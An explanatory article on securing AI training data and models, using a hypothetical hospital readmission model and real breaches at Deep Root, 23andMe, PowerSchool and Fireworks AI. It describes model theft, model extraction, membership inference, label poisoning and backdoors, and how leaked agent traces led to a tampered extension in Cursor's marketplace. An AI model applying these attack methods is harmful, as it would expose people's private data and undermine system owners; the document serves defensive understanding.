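# Security of AI training data and predictive models against breaches in interconnected systems

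## What a breach of an AI system can expose

A predictive model is a trained program that turns an input into a prediction. The prediction may be a risk score, a class (tumour or no tumour) or, in the large language models behind chatbots, the next word of a text. Building and running such a program takes a good deal besides the program itself: the records it learned from, the files that store what it learned, the software that carries questions in and answers out, and the passwords that let these parts reach one another. Several organisations usually hold the parts between them. A breach, meaning unauthorised access to data or models or the copying of either, can therefore expose much more than a list of customers. (The legal meaning of the word is narrower.)

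Systems that classify or forecast still make up most industrial uses of AI, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), although language models get most of the attention. Most American hospitals run such systems. One of them is a convenient example because it is small enough to follow from end to end.

### A hospital's model, from the records to the ward

Suppose a hospital wants to predict, before a patient goes home, how likely the patient is to return within 30 days. It has a financial reason to do so, because Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, can withhold up to 3% of a hospital's base inpatient payments if too many patients return (Ghosh, Khezrimotlagh and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*). This hypothetical example also draws realistic details from that study.

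The hospital and its software supplier hold names, dates, diagnoses and treatments in the record system. A thief who breaks into it gets material for fraud and blackmail, much as in any hospital breach. The model's builders copy part of these records into a table with one row per hospital stay. This table is the training data, the examples from which the model learns. In the smaller version that Ghosh and colleagues tried, each row held 11 inputs (five diagnosis codes, five procedure codes and a score for other illnesses) and the outcome to predict, which was whether the patient came back. They drew 50,000 visits from a New York State database and set aside 10,000 to test the models. Other teams use more, such as the 200,799 stays at eight hospitals in *Machine learning predictions of unplanned readmissions using electronic medical records* (Havranek, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

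The invented hospital's table contains no names, but a number links each patient's visits. Someone who knows a few of a neighbour's diagnoses and operations may be able to find that neighbour's row and read the rest of it. The table is also a second copy of sensitive data, stored on the data-science team's server, which may be less well protected than the record system.

During training, the program repeatedly makes predictions for a batch of rows, compares them with what happened, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. Anyone with the weights and the model's code can run the model. Some models store yes-or-no questions and thresholds instead of weights, but a file of these can be used in the same way. The training job also needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to a system. Companies also call stored credentials "secrets".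 One credential opens the patient table, and another opens the cloud storage where the results go. A thief who finds the key to the record system can also read later records, such as next month's admissions, until somebody cancels the key.

A training job saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights made during or after training. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a small language model on their records, they saved a checkpoint after each of ten passes through the data and then loaded the best one. A hospital that does the same ends up with ten files, nine of which nobody may ever open again. Each is a working model that a thief could use, offer to a competitor, or search for information about patients.

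To avoid running servers day and night, the hospital uploads the best checkpoint to an inference provider, a company that runs models, and often trains them, for its customers. Real hospitals also use outside hosts. *Development, validation, and web deployment of a rebleeding risk prediction model* describes a Chinese team's calculator that ran as a pilot on the free tier of a commercial web host. The team planned to move it to paid hosting and connect it to the hospital's record system. In the invented case, the provider now has the weights, each patient's inputs, the scores it sends back, and the keys that both sides use to identify themselves. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on language models sold as services, counts the provider as a possible adversary because it sees every input and output. An intruder at the provider may see the same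 things for many customers at once, which is why the 2026 breach at the inference provider Fireworks AI mattered well beyond that company.

If the hospital later adds a language-model assistant that reads the chart, explains the score and drafts a discharge plan, it will also have traces, which are stored records of what an AI system read, wrote and did during a session. One trace can contain a patient's whole chart in plain words, and a password if the assistant came across one.

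Finally, a nurse on the ward sees "34% risk" beside a patient's name, and the score goes into the patient's record. It is new information about the patient that the patient never gave to anyone. An insurer might be interested in a list of such scores even if they predict poorly. The best of the eight models in Ghosh and colleagues' study would rank a patient who returned above one who did not about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

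### Why nobody can recall a copied model

An owner can make a stolen password worthless by changing what the system accepts, but can't disable stolen model weights this way. Weights are numbers in a file, and a thief can run them on any suitable computer, even offline. If a hospital trains a new model after a theft, the stolen copy will still score patients exactly as before and will become outdated only as medicine and patients change.

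In 2023 Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto public platforms, including GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a paper from the innovation company Plexal and GCSCC, an Oxford University cyber-security centre. Taking a file down from one site does not remove the copies people have already made. The same applies to a model released with permission, and *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a guide for data services that check researchers' results before release, treats whatever happens to a model after that point as uncontrolled.

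The owner also cannot see what the thief does with the stolen model. A burst of strange queries to the hospital's server would show up in its logs, but the hospital has no record of queries run on the thief's laptop. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from an open community of security specialists, therefore warns that attackers who obtain a model can prepare attacks on the live system without anyone noticing.

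A model's weights are expensive to produce, because developers must collect data, pay specialists and rent computers, but a thief can copy them in minutes or hours. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, imagines a start-up with no revenue yet, whose executives fear that a competitor with a copy of its weights could reach the market first and put it out of business. A readmission model that predicts barely better than chance would sell for little. It can still reveal more about patients than a better model would, because a model with too many adjustable numbers may fit its training records closely and predict poorly for anyone new.

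How much a model file reveals about its training data depends heavily on the type of model. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, by Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, examines this for the secure facilities where scientists work on health records. The most revealing types store some training records outright. Nearest-neighbour models do this because they make predictions by looking up the most similar past cases, and support vector machines do it because they keep the cases that fix the position of the boundary they draw between classes. Anyone who has the file therefore has those patients' data, without needing a sophisticated attack.

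Ordinary regression is at the other extreme, and Ritchie and colleagues class its coefficients as safe to publish, with one exception that shows where the danger comes from. Suppose the hospital fits the formula

score = *a* + *b* × *x*

where *x* is 1 for patients with a certain rare disease and 0 for everyone else, and the outcome is 1 for a patient who came back and 0 for one who did not. The best-fitting *a* is the average outcome among patients without the disease, and *a* + *b* is the average among those with it. If a single patient has the disease, *a* + *b* is that patient's outcome. With many inputs and thousands of patients each coefficient blends a great many people, and the problem all but disappears.

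Most other models fall somewhere in between. In one of their models, Ghosh and colleagues allowed each decision tree up to 20 yes-or-no splits in a row. A tree that deep can have over a million end points, and they trained on 30,000 records, so the depth limit alone would not stop a branch from ending at one person. Researchers have also extracted information from models that store no records as such, through membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data) and training-data extraction (getting a model to reproduce passages or records from that data).

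### Three routes in

The most familiar route is to break into the owner's systems, for example with a stolen staff password or through an unpatched server. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* covers the theft of a model from a live system through its program files, memory or storage. The development environment is often a richer target because it may hold training data, test data, weights and technical documents together. OWASP's *Development-time threats* treats a leak of this material as harm to both trade secrets and personal data.

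A second route is a supply-chain attack, in which the intruder reaches victims through software or a company they trust, so the hospital may lose its records even if its own security is sound. In December 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to the public index from which programmers install Python software. It imitated a real component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models, and stole data about the environment on users' machines, where programs often keep their credentials. Plexal and GCSCC, who recount the case, also surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations across government and industry about how well they could see their own AI supply chains, and 78% reported limited or partial visibility. The sample is small, though the respondents were interested enough in the subject to attend a workshop on it.

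Customers can only partly reduce the risk from a supplier on their own. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences for hosted language models and found that customers needed the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider.

The last route needs no break-in. Someone with ordinary access to the model sends it inputs and studies the outputs, either to learn about the training data or to rebuild the model, which is called model extraction. Ritchie and colleagues call these attacks "blind", in contrast to "sighted" attacks by someone who holds the full file. Much depends on how detailed the outputs are, since an attacker learns more from a score of 0.3417 than from the word "medium". NIST points out that even if encryption protects the data and the weights throughout training, people who query the finished model may still be able to extract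 information about both.

An attacker can also combine routes, for example by rebuilding a model through queries and then using the copy to attack the training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes data and models as linked assets, where damage to one carries over to the other. Even if only the model leaked, the hospital therefore still has reason to investigate whether patient data was exposed.

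### The assets on a map

Sherman divides the data in the AI supply chain into seven components. He criticizes policymakers in Washington for shifting their focus from one component to another. Around 2018 they focused on the quantity of training data, and later on model weights. Rules written for one component can leave the others exposed.

| Component | What it is | In the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
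| Training data | Examples that shape the model | The table of past stays |
| Testing data | Examples for measuring how well it performs | The stays set aside |
| Model | The whole program: architecture plus weights | The readmission predictor |
| Model architecture | The layout by which data flows through the model | The number and arrangement of its layers |
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training | The contents of a checkpoint |
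| Application programming interfaces (APIs) | Software through which other programs send data and fetch results | The link from the record system to the provider |
| Software development kits (SDKs) | Ready-made code for building such links into an app | A package inside the ward's app |

The first five are data or the model itself. APIs and SDKs are code that moves data, and Sherman includes them because so much passes through them. Testing data is easy to overlook. In one of his examples, a government agency runs a company's model on the agency's private test set over a poorly encrypted connection, and a foreign intelligence service intercepts the set.

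Any of the five can be at rest, in motion or in processing. The hospital's checkpoint is at rest on a disk, in motion during the upload, and in processing when the provider loads it to score a patient. Encryption is routine at rest and in motion but harder in processing, because a computer ordinarily has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it.

Sherman's map leaves out computing hardware and AI agents, which are systems in which a model takes actions as well as giving answers. Credentials and traces are not among the seven either, so the hospital would have to add both to its own inventory.

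### Copied or altered

After a breach, the hospital has to find out whether anyone copied the data or the model, which is a question of confidentiality, and whether anyone changed them, which is a question of integrity. NIST classifies attacks on predictive systems in a similar way, with loss of service as another category, but it puts the copying of models and data under "privacy", the usual term among researchers who study attacks on machine learning.

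An integrity attack on the readmission model might be very hard to notice. An intruder with permission to edit the training table changes "came back" to "did not come back" for patients with kidney failure. The next model trained on the table gives such patients low scores, and the ward sends them home without the follow-up they needed. The intruder took no data, so a search for stolen data finds nothing. The intruder could instead plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in the input.

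Copying and alteration also leave different evidence. To detect copying, the hospital checks records of who opened which file and how much data went out. To detect alteration, it can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with one taken before the breach. A match shows that the file has not changed since then, but not that the training data was sound to begin with. Sherman makes the same point about encryption and access controls, which cannot catch bad examples already in the data when an organisation collected it.

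If the hospital does find that its model has been altered, it can restore a clean checkpoint, but it has no such remedy for a copied model. It also has to know which checkpoint is clean, and if the false entries were in the table before training began, all ten checkpoints may be faulty.

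## Leaked records and predicted scores: Deep Root, 23andMe and PowerSchool

The hypothetical hospital could lose its patient table or its list of risk scores while its model stayed safe. Deep Root Analytics, 23andMe and PowerSchool each had a breach of roughly that kind. Outsiders could reach records about people and the links between those records, and at Deep Root and 23andMe they could also reach predictions. There is no sign that anyone took a model.

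### 198 million voters and their likely opinions

Deep Root was a data firm that worked for the Republican National Committee in the 2016 US presidential election. On 12 June 2017 Chris Vickery, an analyst at the security company UpGuard, found that anyone with the web address could open the firm's storage area, or "bucket", on Amazon's cloud without a password. According to UpGuard's *The RNC Files* (2017), anyone could download 1.1 terabytes of files, and Vickery finished copying them on 14 June. Deep Root closed the bucket that night, after he had alerted the federal authorities.

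The files covered about 198 million people. Some came from Data Trust, which kept the party's voter file, and listed names, birth dates, home addresses, phone numbers and party registration. The same rows also included "modeled" religion and ethnicity, which were guesses. Other files came from a third contractor, TargetPoint Consulting, so one firm's mistake exposed data from all three.

The largest set of predictions was in a 50-gigabyte file with one row per voter. Each score, between 0 and 1, was the estimated likelihood that the voter supported a candidate or held an opinion. The scores covered having voted for Obama in 2012, wanting to repeal his health-care law, believing that drug companies do great damage, and being a reluctant Trump voter. Many columns came in pairs, one for agreeing and one for disagreeing, so the file covered fewer questions than it had columns.

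UpGuard describes 46 columns of scores for 198 million people, or about 9.1 billion predictions. The usual figure of 9.5 billion appears in The Intercept's *Republican Data Mining Firm Exposed Personal Information for Virtually Every American Voter* (2017) with a count of 48 columns, and 48 × 198 million is about 9.5 billion. The two extra columns are probably the voter's ID and state, which aren't predictions.

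The score file contained no names, only a 32-character ID for each voter. But another file in the same bucket listed those IDs with names and addresses, so leaving out the names protected nobody. Anyone could match a score to a person in one step, and UpGuard's writer looked up his own scores this way.

According to SecurityWeek, Deep Root said it had no evidence that anyone except Vickery had accessed the files. UpGuard did not know how long the bucket had been open. The exposure is documented, but it is not known whether anyone stole the data.

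### How a leaked prediction differs from a leaked fact

A voter's score of 0.8 for wanting to repeal a health-care law was predicted, like the hospital's risk score, rather than supplied by the voter, as a birth date is. Staying silent would not have kept the score out of the file, and a voter who doesn't know it exists can't ask anyone to correct it.

Some of the scores will also be misleading, even if the model is well calibrated, meaning that 80% of the people it scores at 0.8 hold the predicted opinion. Of 1,000 such people, 200 do not, and the file doesn't show which ones. An employer or harasser using the list would treat all 1,000 alike. Those 200 would also have no equivalent of a birth certificate, which can correct a wrong birth date, to show that the prediction is wrong.

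The accuracy of Deep Root's scores is hard to judge. UpGuard's writer called his own scores "astoundingly accurate", but he was one person judging scores he had already read. Many of the columns also correlate with party, so a model based on little more than a voter's registration would look impressive to a typical Republican or Democrat. UpGuard reported no test on a larger group. The leak could still do harm if the scores were poor, since people can also suffer from being labeled wrongly.

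Leaked predictions are more limited than a leaked model but easier to use. Deep Root's main score file covered a fixed set of voters and, judging by the file's name, dated from 12 January 2017. A thief with the model could have scored new voters, or rescored the old ones as their circumstances changed, but would have needed the right inputs and some skill, which the finished scores did not require.

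Leaked scores can help someone imitate the model that produced them. The bucket held voters' details in some files and their scores in others, with an ID to join them, so a competitor could have trained a new model on the pairs to imitate the original. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and here it would not have required querying the original. The imitation would be worse if the original had used information that was not in the bucket. UpGuard did not report that anyone had tried this, but a company that stores inputs and scores together should count it among the risks.

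### 382 other people for every account

23andMe sells DNA tests that tell customers about their ancestry, their health risks and their genetic relatives. In 2023 an attacker took usernames and passwords stolen from other websites and tried them on 23andMe's login page. This method, called credential stuffing, works because people reuse passwords. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025), carried out with the UK regulator, found that the attacker entered 18,222 accounts between 29 April and 20 September 2023. The breach affected 6,984,430 customers, almost half of the total. The number of other people exposed for each account opened was therefore

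(6,984,430 − 18,222) ÷ 18,222 ≈ 382.

The ratio is approximate because the company's figures are not fully consistent. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives about 14,601 successful logins for a slightly shorter period, which would raise the ratio to about 477.

The attacker could see many more profiles than the accounts they broke into because of an optional feature named DNA Relatives. It shows a customer the profiles of up to 1,500 other customers who share some of the same DNA, or 5,000 on the more expensive subscription. At 1,500 each, the 18,222 accounts would have shown about 27 million profiles, more than the company's 14.9 million customers. The attacker must have seen many of the same people repeatedly, since relatives have relatives in common, and some accounts may not have had the feature switched on.

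For each relative, the attacker could see a display name, the percentage of DNA shared and a "predicted relationship", which 23andMe works out from the number and total length of matching stretches of DNA. Many relatives had also chosen to share their birth year, location or ancestry report. The accounts the attacker entered exposed more, including 8,217 health reports, which list genetic variants that raise the risk of certain diseases. The company first said the attacker had downloaded the raw DNA data of 18 people and later revised the number to four. The regulators did not verify either number.

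Connections between people can reveal information that no individual profile contains. As the ICO explains, two Ashkenazi Jewish people are very likely to share long stretches of identical DNA, so a match with an Ashkenazi customer suggests that the other customer is Ashkenazi too. The attacker posted links to files labelled "Ashkenazi DNA Data of Celebrities" and "Chinese Ancestry", among others. An earlier seller, who claimed to hold 10 million records, had offered to sort them by ethnicity for an extra fee.

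23andMe told the regulators that the attackers had not broken into any account that used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, or any account whose owner signed in through Apple or Google. About 22% of customers used one of these protections. Those who had joined DNA Relatives were still exposed, because their profiles also appeared in the accounts of relatives with weaker security. Only the company could have prevented this, by requiring multi-factor authentication for everyone or by showing fewer relatives to each account.

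According to regulators, the relatives exposed in the 23andMe breach were customers who had opted in to the company's relative-matching feature. An article in The Conversation claims that the breach also gave hackers information about people who had never used the service. One person's DNA does reveal something about untested relatives, but a thief would have to infer it, because those relatives had no profiles to download.

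23andMe had several chances to notice the attack. On 6 July 2023 the attacker logged in to a single account more than a million times and crashed the site. Later that month there were attempts to transfer about 400 customers' profiles to other accounts, and in August someone wrote to the company claiming to have its data. Staff investigated the message for four days and dismissed it as a hoax. In September the attacker got into another 4,364 accounts. The company also subscribed to a security service that could compare customers' passwords with 847 million leaked ones, but had left that function off and used a list of 20,000 instead.

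Both regulators concluded in June 2025 that the company's security had been inadequate and its breach notices incomplete. The ICO fined it £2.31 million, about half of what it had first proposed, after taking account of the company's worsening finances. 23andMe had filed for bankruptcy that March. More settlements followed in 2026:

- In July a judge approved $46.75 million for victims, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves $46.75 Million Payout for 23andMe Data Breach Victims* (2026).
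- The same month Maundrill (2026), in *23andMe Faces New Security Mandates in $18m Data Breach Settlement*, reported an agreement with 42 US attorneys general that also imposed security requirements.
- In October California settled for $6 million, subject to court approval.

Smalley (2026), in *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*, adds that the customers' genetic data and saliva samples now belong to a non-profit institute created by 23andMe's founder, Anne Wojcicki. The California settlement preserves customers' right to have both destroyed, but doing so would not delete the copies the thief took.

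### The PowerSchool records

PowerSchool supplies software that North American schools use to store grades, attendance and pupils' personal details. In December 2024 an intruder used a compromised credential to copy records from it. Nhando's *Unmasking EdTech's Surveillance Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (2026) puts the total at more than 62 million student records and nearly 10 million teacher records. The National Law Review reports 60 million students and 10 million teachers, while Bloomberg Law's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026) reports about 50 million people in total. The system served nearly 50 million students at the time, so the higher counts make sense only if it also held former pupils' records. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Newfoundland and Labrador found in its Report P-2026-001 that the breach extended well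 beyond current students and teachers.

The records contained names, addresses, birth dates and, for many people, Social Security numbers. Some also covered school discipline, family income, custody arrangements, disabilities and medical conditions, including childhood diagnoses that former pupils cannot change as they could a leaked password.

According to Nhando, PowerSchool had not made multi-factor authentication compulsory for all accounts. The company's repairs, listed in a letter from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025), are consistent with this. They include putting the customer support portal behind a private network that requires multi-factor authentication.

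Some schools also let PowerSchool's support staff keep remote access to their student systems for longer than any particular repair needed. Some left required security terms out of their contracts and had no effective way to check whether PowerSchool used multi-factor authentication. These findings come from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach*. Alberta's commissioner also blamed PowerSchool, and Global News quotes her on "significant gaps" in the company's security.

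PowerSchool paid a ransom to stop the intruder from publishing the data, according to the law firm Torkin Manes. In October 2025 a US court sentenced Matthew Lane, aged 20, to four years in prison and ordered him to pay $14 million in restitution, most of which he will probably never pay. Canada's federal privacy commissioner had ended his investigation that July in return for security commitments (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2025).

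The American lawsuits are slower. In March 2026, a federal judge in California let some of the claims proceed against PowerSchool and its parent company, the investment firm Bain Capital. The plaintiffs say Bain directed PowerSchool to move cybersecurity work to contractors abroad. A week later, the judge ruled that one contractor, Movate, must also face claims, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026). The rulings did not decide who was at fault.

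### Did the stolen records become training data?

Nhando, a human rights lawyer, argues that the harm has spread into AI. She first writes that the stolen records "may already be embedded" in systems for credit scoring, hiring and insurance, but by the end of her essay she states as fact that the breach has "embedded their personal information in AI training datasets". The possibility is a reasonable worry, but stating it as fact requires evidence about these particular records.

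As evidence, Nhando cites LAION-5B, a collection of images from the public internet that developers used to train image generators and that contained a lot of personal information. She also describes how researchers in 2023 got ChatGPT to reproduce pieces of its training data, including email addresses and phone numbers. These cases show that personal data on the open web can end up in a training set, and that a model can sometimes reproduce it. Neither case involves a PowerSchool record, and Nhando names no dataset or model in which anyone has found one.

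For the claim to be true, a copy of the records must still have existed after the ransom was paid. That is plausible, because PowerSchool cannot check that every copy was deleted, and the National Law Review reports that the intruder had moved the data to a cloud provider in Ukraine. Someone who builds training sets must then have obtained a copy. If the records were on a public website, an automated collector might have picked them up, much as happened with LAION-5B. If they were traded only in private criminal markets, a lender or insurer would have had to buy them, directly or through a data broker who hid their source. Finally, a developer must have kept the records in the data and trained a model on it. Nhando documents none of the steps after the theft.

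She also describes the stolen data as "inputs to AI systems", which could instead refer to data entered in a prompt. For example, a criminal could paste a child's record into a chatbot to write a convincing scam message. That can do serious harm even if the record never enters a training set.

Finding the records in a dataset would be the most direct proof. A matching name and birth date would not be enough, because they could have come from a school newsletter or a different breach. A match on an internal student number, a misspelt address and a disciplinary entry together would be much more convincing. A fictitious pupil whom a school had entered in its system before December 2024, and nowhere else, would be the best evidence. Even then, investigators would have to rule out a legitimate route, since a school or supplier might have used the same records to train its own model. Download logs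 or purchase records dated after the breach could show how the records were obtained.

Schools could help with such a search without sharing children's records again. They still have the originals, so they could hash distinctive entries and ask dataset owners to look for matches. Both sides would first have to put dates, names and addresses into the same format for the hashes to match. They would also need to keep the hashes secret or compute them with a secret key, because an outsider could otherwise guess likely entries and check them against the hashes.

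If only the finished model is available, researchers can try to make it reproduce a record. If it reproduced a rare combination of details, that would be strong evidence that it was trained on that record, but not that the record came from the theft. A failed attempt would prove little, because a model may never repeat a record it was trained on.

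## Fireworks AI: a hosting company's breach reaches its customers

PowerSchool's schools lost their pupils' records because an intruder obtained a credential to the supplier's systems. A similar breach affected customers of Fireworks AI, an inference provider, in October 2026. Fireworks held its customers' training data, partly built models, and keys to their own storage, a wider range of material than PowerSchool held. Three customers have traced losses to the breach: Cursor, which makes an AI code editor; Notion, which makes software for notes and documents; and the ride-hailing company Uber.

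Fireworks runs open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, for companies that would rather not run them on their own machines. It also trains customised versions of these models. According to Contrary Research's *Fireworks AI*, customers can either share computers and pay by use, or reserve processors for themselves and get stronger isolation. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company has more than 10,000 customers and that investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026.

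In its documentation page *Data security*, Fireworks AI promised to encrypt all the models and datasets it stored. It also told customers that it gave each account only the access that account needed and watched for suspicious activity in real time. Encryption at rest helps if somebody steals a disk, but it does little against an intruder with a valid credential, because the storage system decrypts files for any account that has permission to read them.

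### Two intrusions in October

On 6 October Fireworks found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the company's two public bulletins on the incident. In the first, Fireworks said the intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. An evaluation job runs a model on test questions and marks the answers. It may need a key to fetch the questions from the customer's storage, or to call another company's model to mark the answers. Programmers often keep such keys out of the code by passing them as environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. The intruder could therefore read keys and tokens that customers had entrusted to Fireworks.

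Fireworks added that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the live questions and answers that pass through a model).

The second intrusion came through one of Fireworks' suppliers. On 23 October, a cloud company that hosted its research and development machines had a security incident. The next day, an intruder used that company to reach the Fireworks machines and ran "an unauthorized workload", which affected more customer data, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report Claims Journal carried, that this breach included tens of thousands of files, some of them with customer data. The file count is a poor measure of the damage because one file can hold a single chat or a million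 rows.

On 9 November, Fireworks published a revised report after hiring Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team found that the early-October intruder had also reached customers' account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models".

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 6 October | Fireworks finds the misuse of its credentials |
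| 7 October | An intruder reads Uber's driver data |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber, which cuts the connection |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines |
| 29 October | An attacker plants a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders reached some of its data |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes its revised account |
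| 10 November | Uber begins notifying drivers |

### How far the first bulletin could reassure anyone

The two bulletins do not strictly contradict each other, because "no evidence" described only what staff had found so far. To learn whether somebody copied a file, investigators need a log of who opened it. They then have to separate the intruder's access from legitimate access, which is slow when both used the same credentials. Fireworks has not made clear whether it had the relevant logs in early October and was still working through them, or found the evidence some other way.

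The first bulletin was also less reassuring than it looked, because Fireworks admitted in it that customers' keys had been taken. A stolen key to a customer's storage exposes whatever is in that storage, even if it is on another company's servers. Uber kept its driver data in cloud storage it had set up itself, so Fireworks could have accurately reported that nobody had touched the datasets on its own machines while a thief was reading Uber's. Customers urgently needed to list what each stored key could open and cancel the key, without waiting to hear whether Fireworks had lost a dataset.

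Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that, according to Fireworks, the company does not store payment card numbers and found no impact on its Inference, Training SDK and Nexus products. Inference is the live service that answers queries. However, intruders reached a stored dataset of Notion users' chats, which Notion had sent to Fireworks so that a model could sort them into categories. What people type to a model can therefore leak without anyone intercepting live traffic, as long as some company keeps a copy.

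### What an incomplete model is worth

Fireworks' phrase "incomplete models" is ambiguous, and what the thief gained depends on its meaning. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, writes "unfinished model weights", which suggests checkpoints from training runs still in progress. David writes "incomplete model weights", which could also mean that the thief got only some of a model's files.

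An unfinished checkpoint can be nearly as useful to a thief as the final one. A customer that customises an open-weight model starts with one that already works, and training gradually adapts it to the customer's task. A copy from halfway through will usually run and may already do most of what the customer wanted. The thief could also continue the training, particularly if they have the customer's dataset. A checkpoint from early in training an entirely new model would be much less useful, because such a model starts from random numbers and at first produces nonsense.

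Missing files can make a stolen model unusable. Developers usually split the weights of a large model across several files, each holding some of its layers. Data passes through the layers in order, so a gap in the middle normally ruins the output. If the customer had started from an open-weight model, the thief could try to fill the gap with the matching layers of the public original. The result would probably perform worse than the customer's model, but it might still be usable, because customising often changes the weights only slightly.

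There is also a kind of file that looks incomplete and hardly is. Fireworks stores LoRA adapters, which are small sets of adjustments to a larger model. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. Suppose one layer of the original model has a table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Instead of saving a whole new table, the training program saves two thin ones, *B* and *A*, and the customised layer uses

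*W* + *B* × *A*.

If *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, the two hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16,777,216 in *W*, so the adapter is 128 times smaller. The adapter is useless by itself, but anyone can download an open-weight *W*, and adding the adapter to it takes minutes. Fireworks has not said that intruders took any adapters. If they did, calling the stolen file "incomplete" would be accurate but would understate the loss.

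For many customers, the datasets were probably the worse loss, because nobody else could get those examples. The starting model is public and computers can be rented, so a thief with the training data can build an imitation for roughly the price of the training run.

### Cursor: from old training traces to a tampered extension

Cursor's editor includes an AI agent that reads a programmer's files, runs commands and writes code. Records of the agent's work, called traces, make good training data because they show the request, the steps the agent took and often whether the result worked. Because traces record what the agent read, they can also contain credentials, such as a database password from a settings file.

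Cursor shared some of these traces with Fireworks through a storage bucket and issued Fireworks a key to open it. They came from sessions outside the editor's Privacy Mode, which Cursor was permitted to use for training, and mostly dated from 2025. In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company gives its account of the attack:

1. An attacker obtained the key, which Fireworks had exposed, and copied traces from the bucket.
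2. A small number of traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. Starting with these, the attacker got into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used.
3. Those tools gave access to archived source code, support emails, product usage figures, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to put tampered copies of an extension into Cursor's marketplace.

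In the second step, passwords from the traces opened Cursor's own tools, which is odd because one would expect customers' traces to contain customers' passwords. The most likely explanation is that Cursor's programmers use Cursor, so some of the traces were theirs. The company has not confirmed this.

Removing credentials from traces is difficult. A program can search for recognisable patterns, such as the fixed prefix that many companies put at the start of their keys, but a password made of ordinary words looks like any other text. A password in a year-old trace is harmless if somebody has since changed it, but at least some of the passwords in these traces still worked.

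The bucket was read-only, so the key let its holder copy the traces but not change them. The traces the attacker read included the means to get into other systems, one of which eventually gave the attacker permission to write. The data theft had led to altered software within weeks, at most, of the first known misuse at Fireworks.

The extension was Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions from Open VSX, a public source, and keeps copies in a cache, a temporary store that speeds up downloads. The attacker replaced copies only in the cache. Anthropic had not published the tampered version and Open VSX never held it, so a programmer inspecting the extension at its source would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the cached copy's hash with the original's could have revealed the switch.

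The tampered copies were available for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions that day, though some may not have received them or had their machines infected. Cursor warned users who had installed an affected version that uninstalling it might not be enough.

The original leak looks tiny compared with these 5,000. According to Cursor, it exposed the traces of fewer than 0.05% of users and the API credentials of less than 0.01% of customers, or fewer than 100 in every million. These percentages don't measure what each leaked secret gives access to, and a staff member's secret can matter more than thousands belonging to customers.

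Cursor keeps the code it ships in a separate system, which the attacker never entered. The breach also leaked no signing keys, which let a company mark an update as genuine. With access to that system and the keys, an attacker might have sent a malicious version of the editor to every user. Cursor last saw the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked an attempt. It has since replaced all the credentials in use across its internal systems, moved its models off Fireworks and begun scanning more of its data for secrets.

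### Notion: test data first, then customers' chats

Notion ran open-weight models on Fireworks for its own product. It also had Fireworks classify chats for Insights, a feature that told customers how their staff were using Notion's AI assistant. Classification is a simple kind of prediction, but the model still has to process the whole chat.

Fireworks informed Notion in stages. Notion (2026) says Fireworks first contacted it on the evening of 2 November, nearly four weeks after finding the misuse of its credentials and nine days after the second intrusion. The dataset in question turned out to be synthetic data that Notion had made up for testing, and it contained no customer data. Notion still disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks on 4 November. Two days later, Fireworks warned that intruders might have reached customer data. On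 8 November it confirmed the final dataset, in which Notion found transcripts of real chats.

Notion was right to disconnect quickly even though the first report looked harmless, because it could not know whether that report was complete. But deleting the data could only prevent further copying, and the intruders already had access to the transcripts by then.

The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, each of which is the shared area of one team or company. For the vast majority of these, the transcripts were not labelled with who wrote them or which workspace they came from. They also left out the results of tool calls, such as the contents of a document the assistant had looked up. These omissions would have reduced the harm considerably. Notion says the unlabelled chats came with no information linking them to names, unlike the voter data at Deep Root, where another file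 in the same bucket linked each voter's ID to a name.

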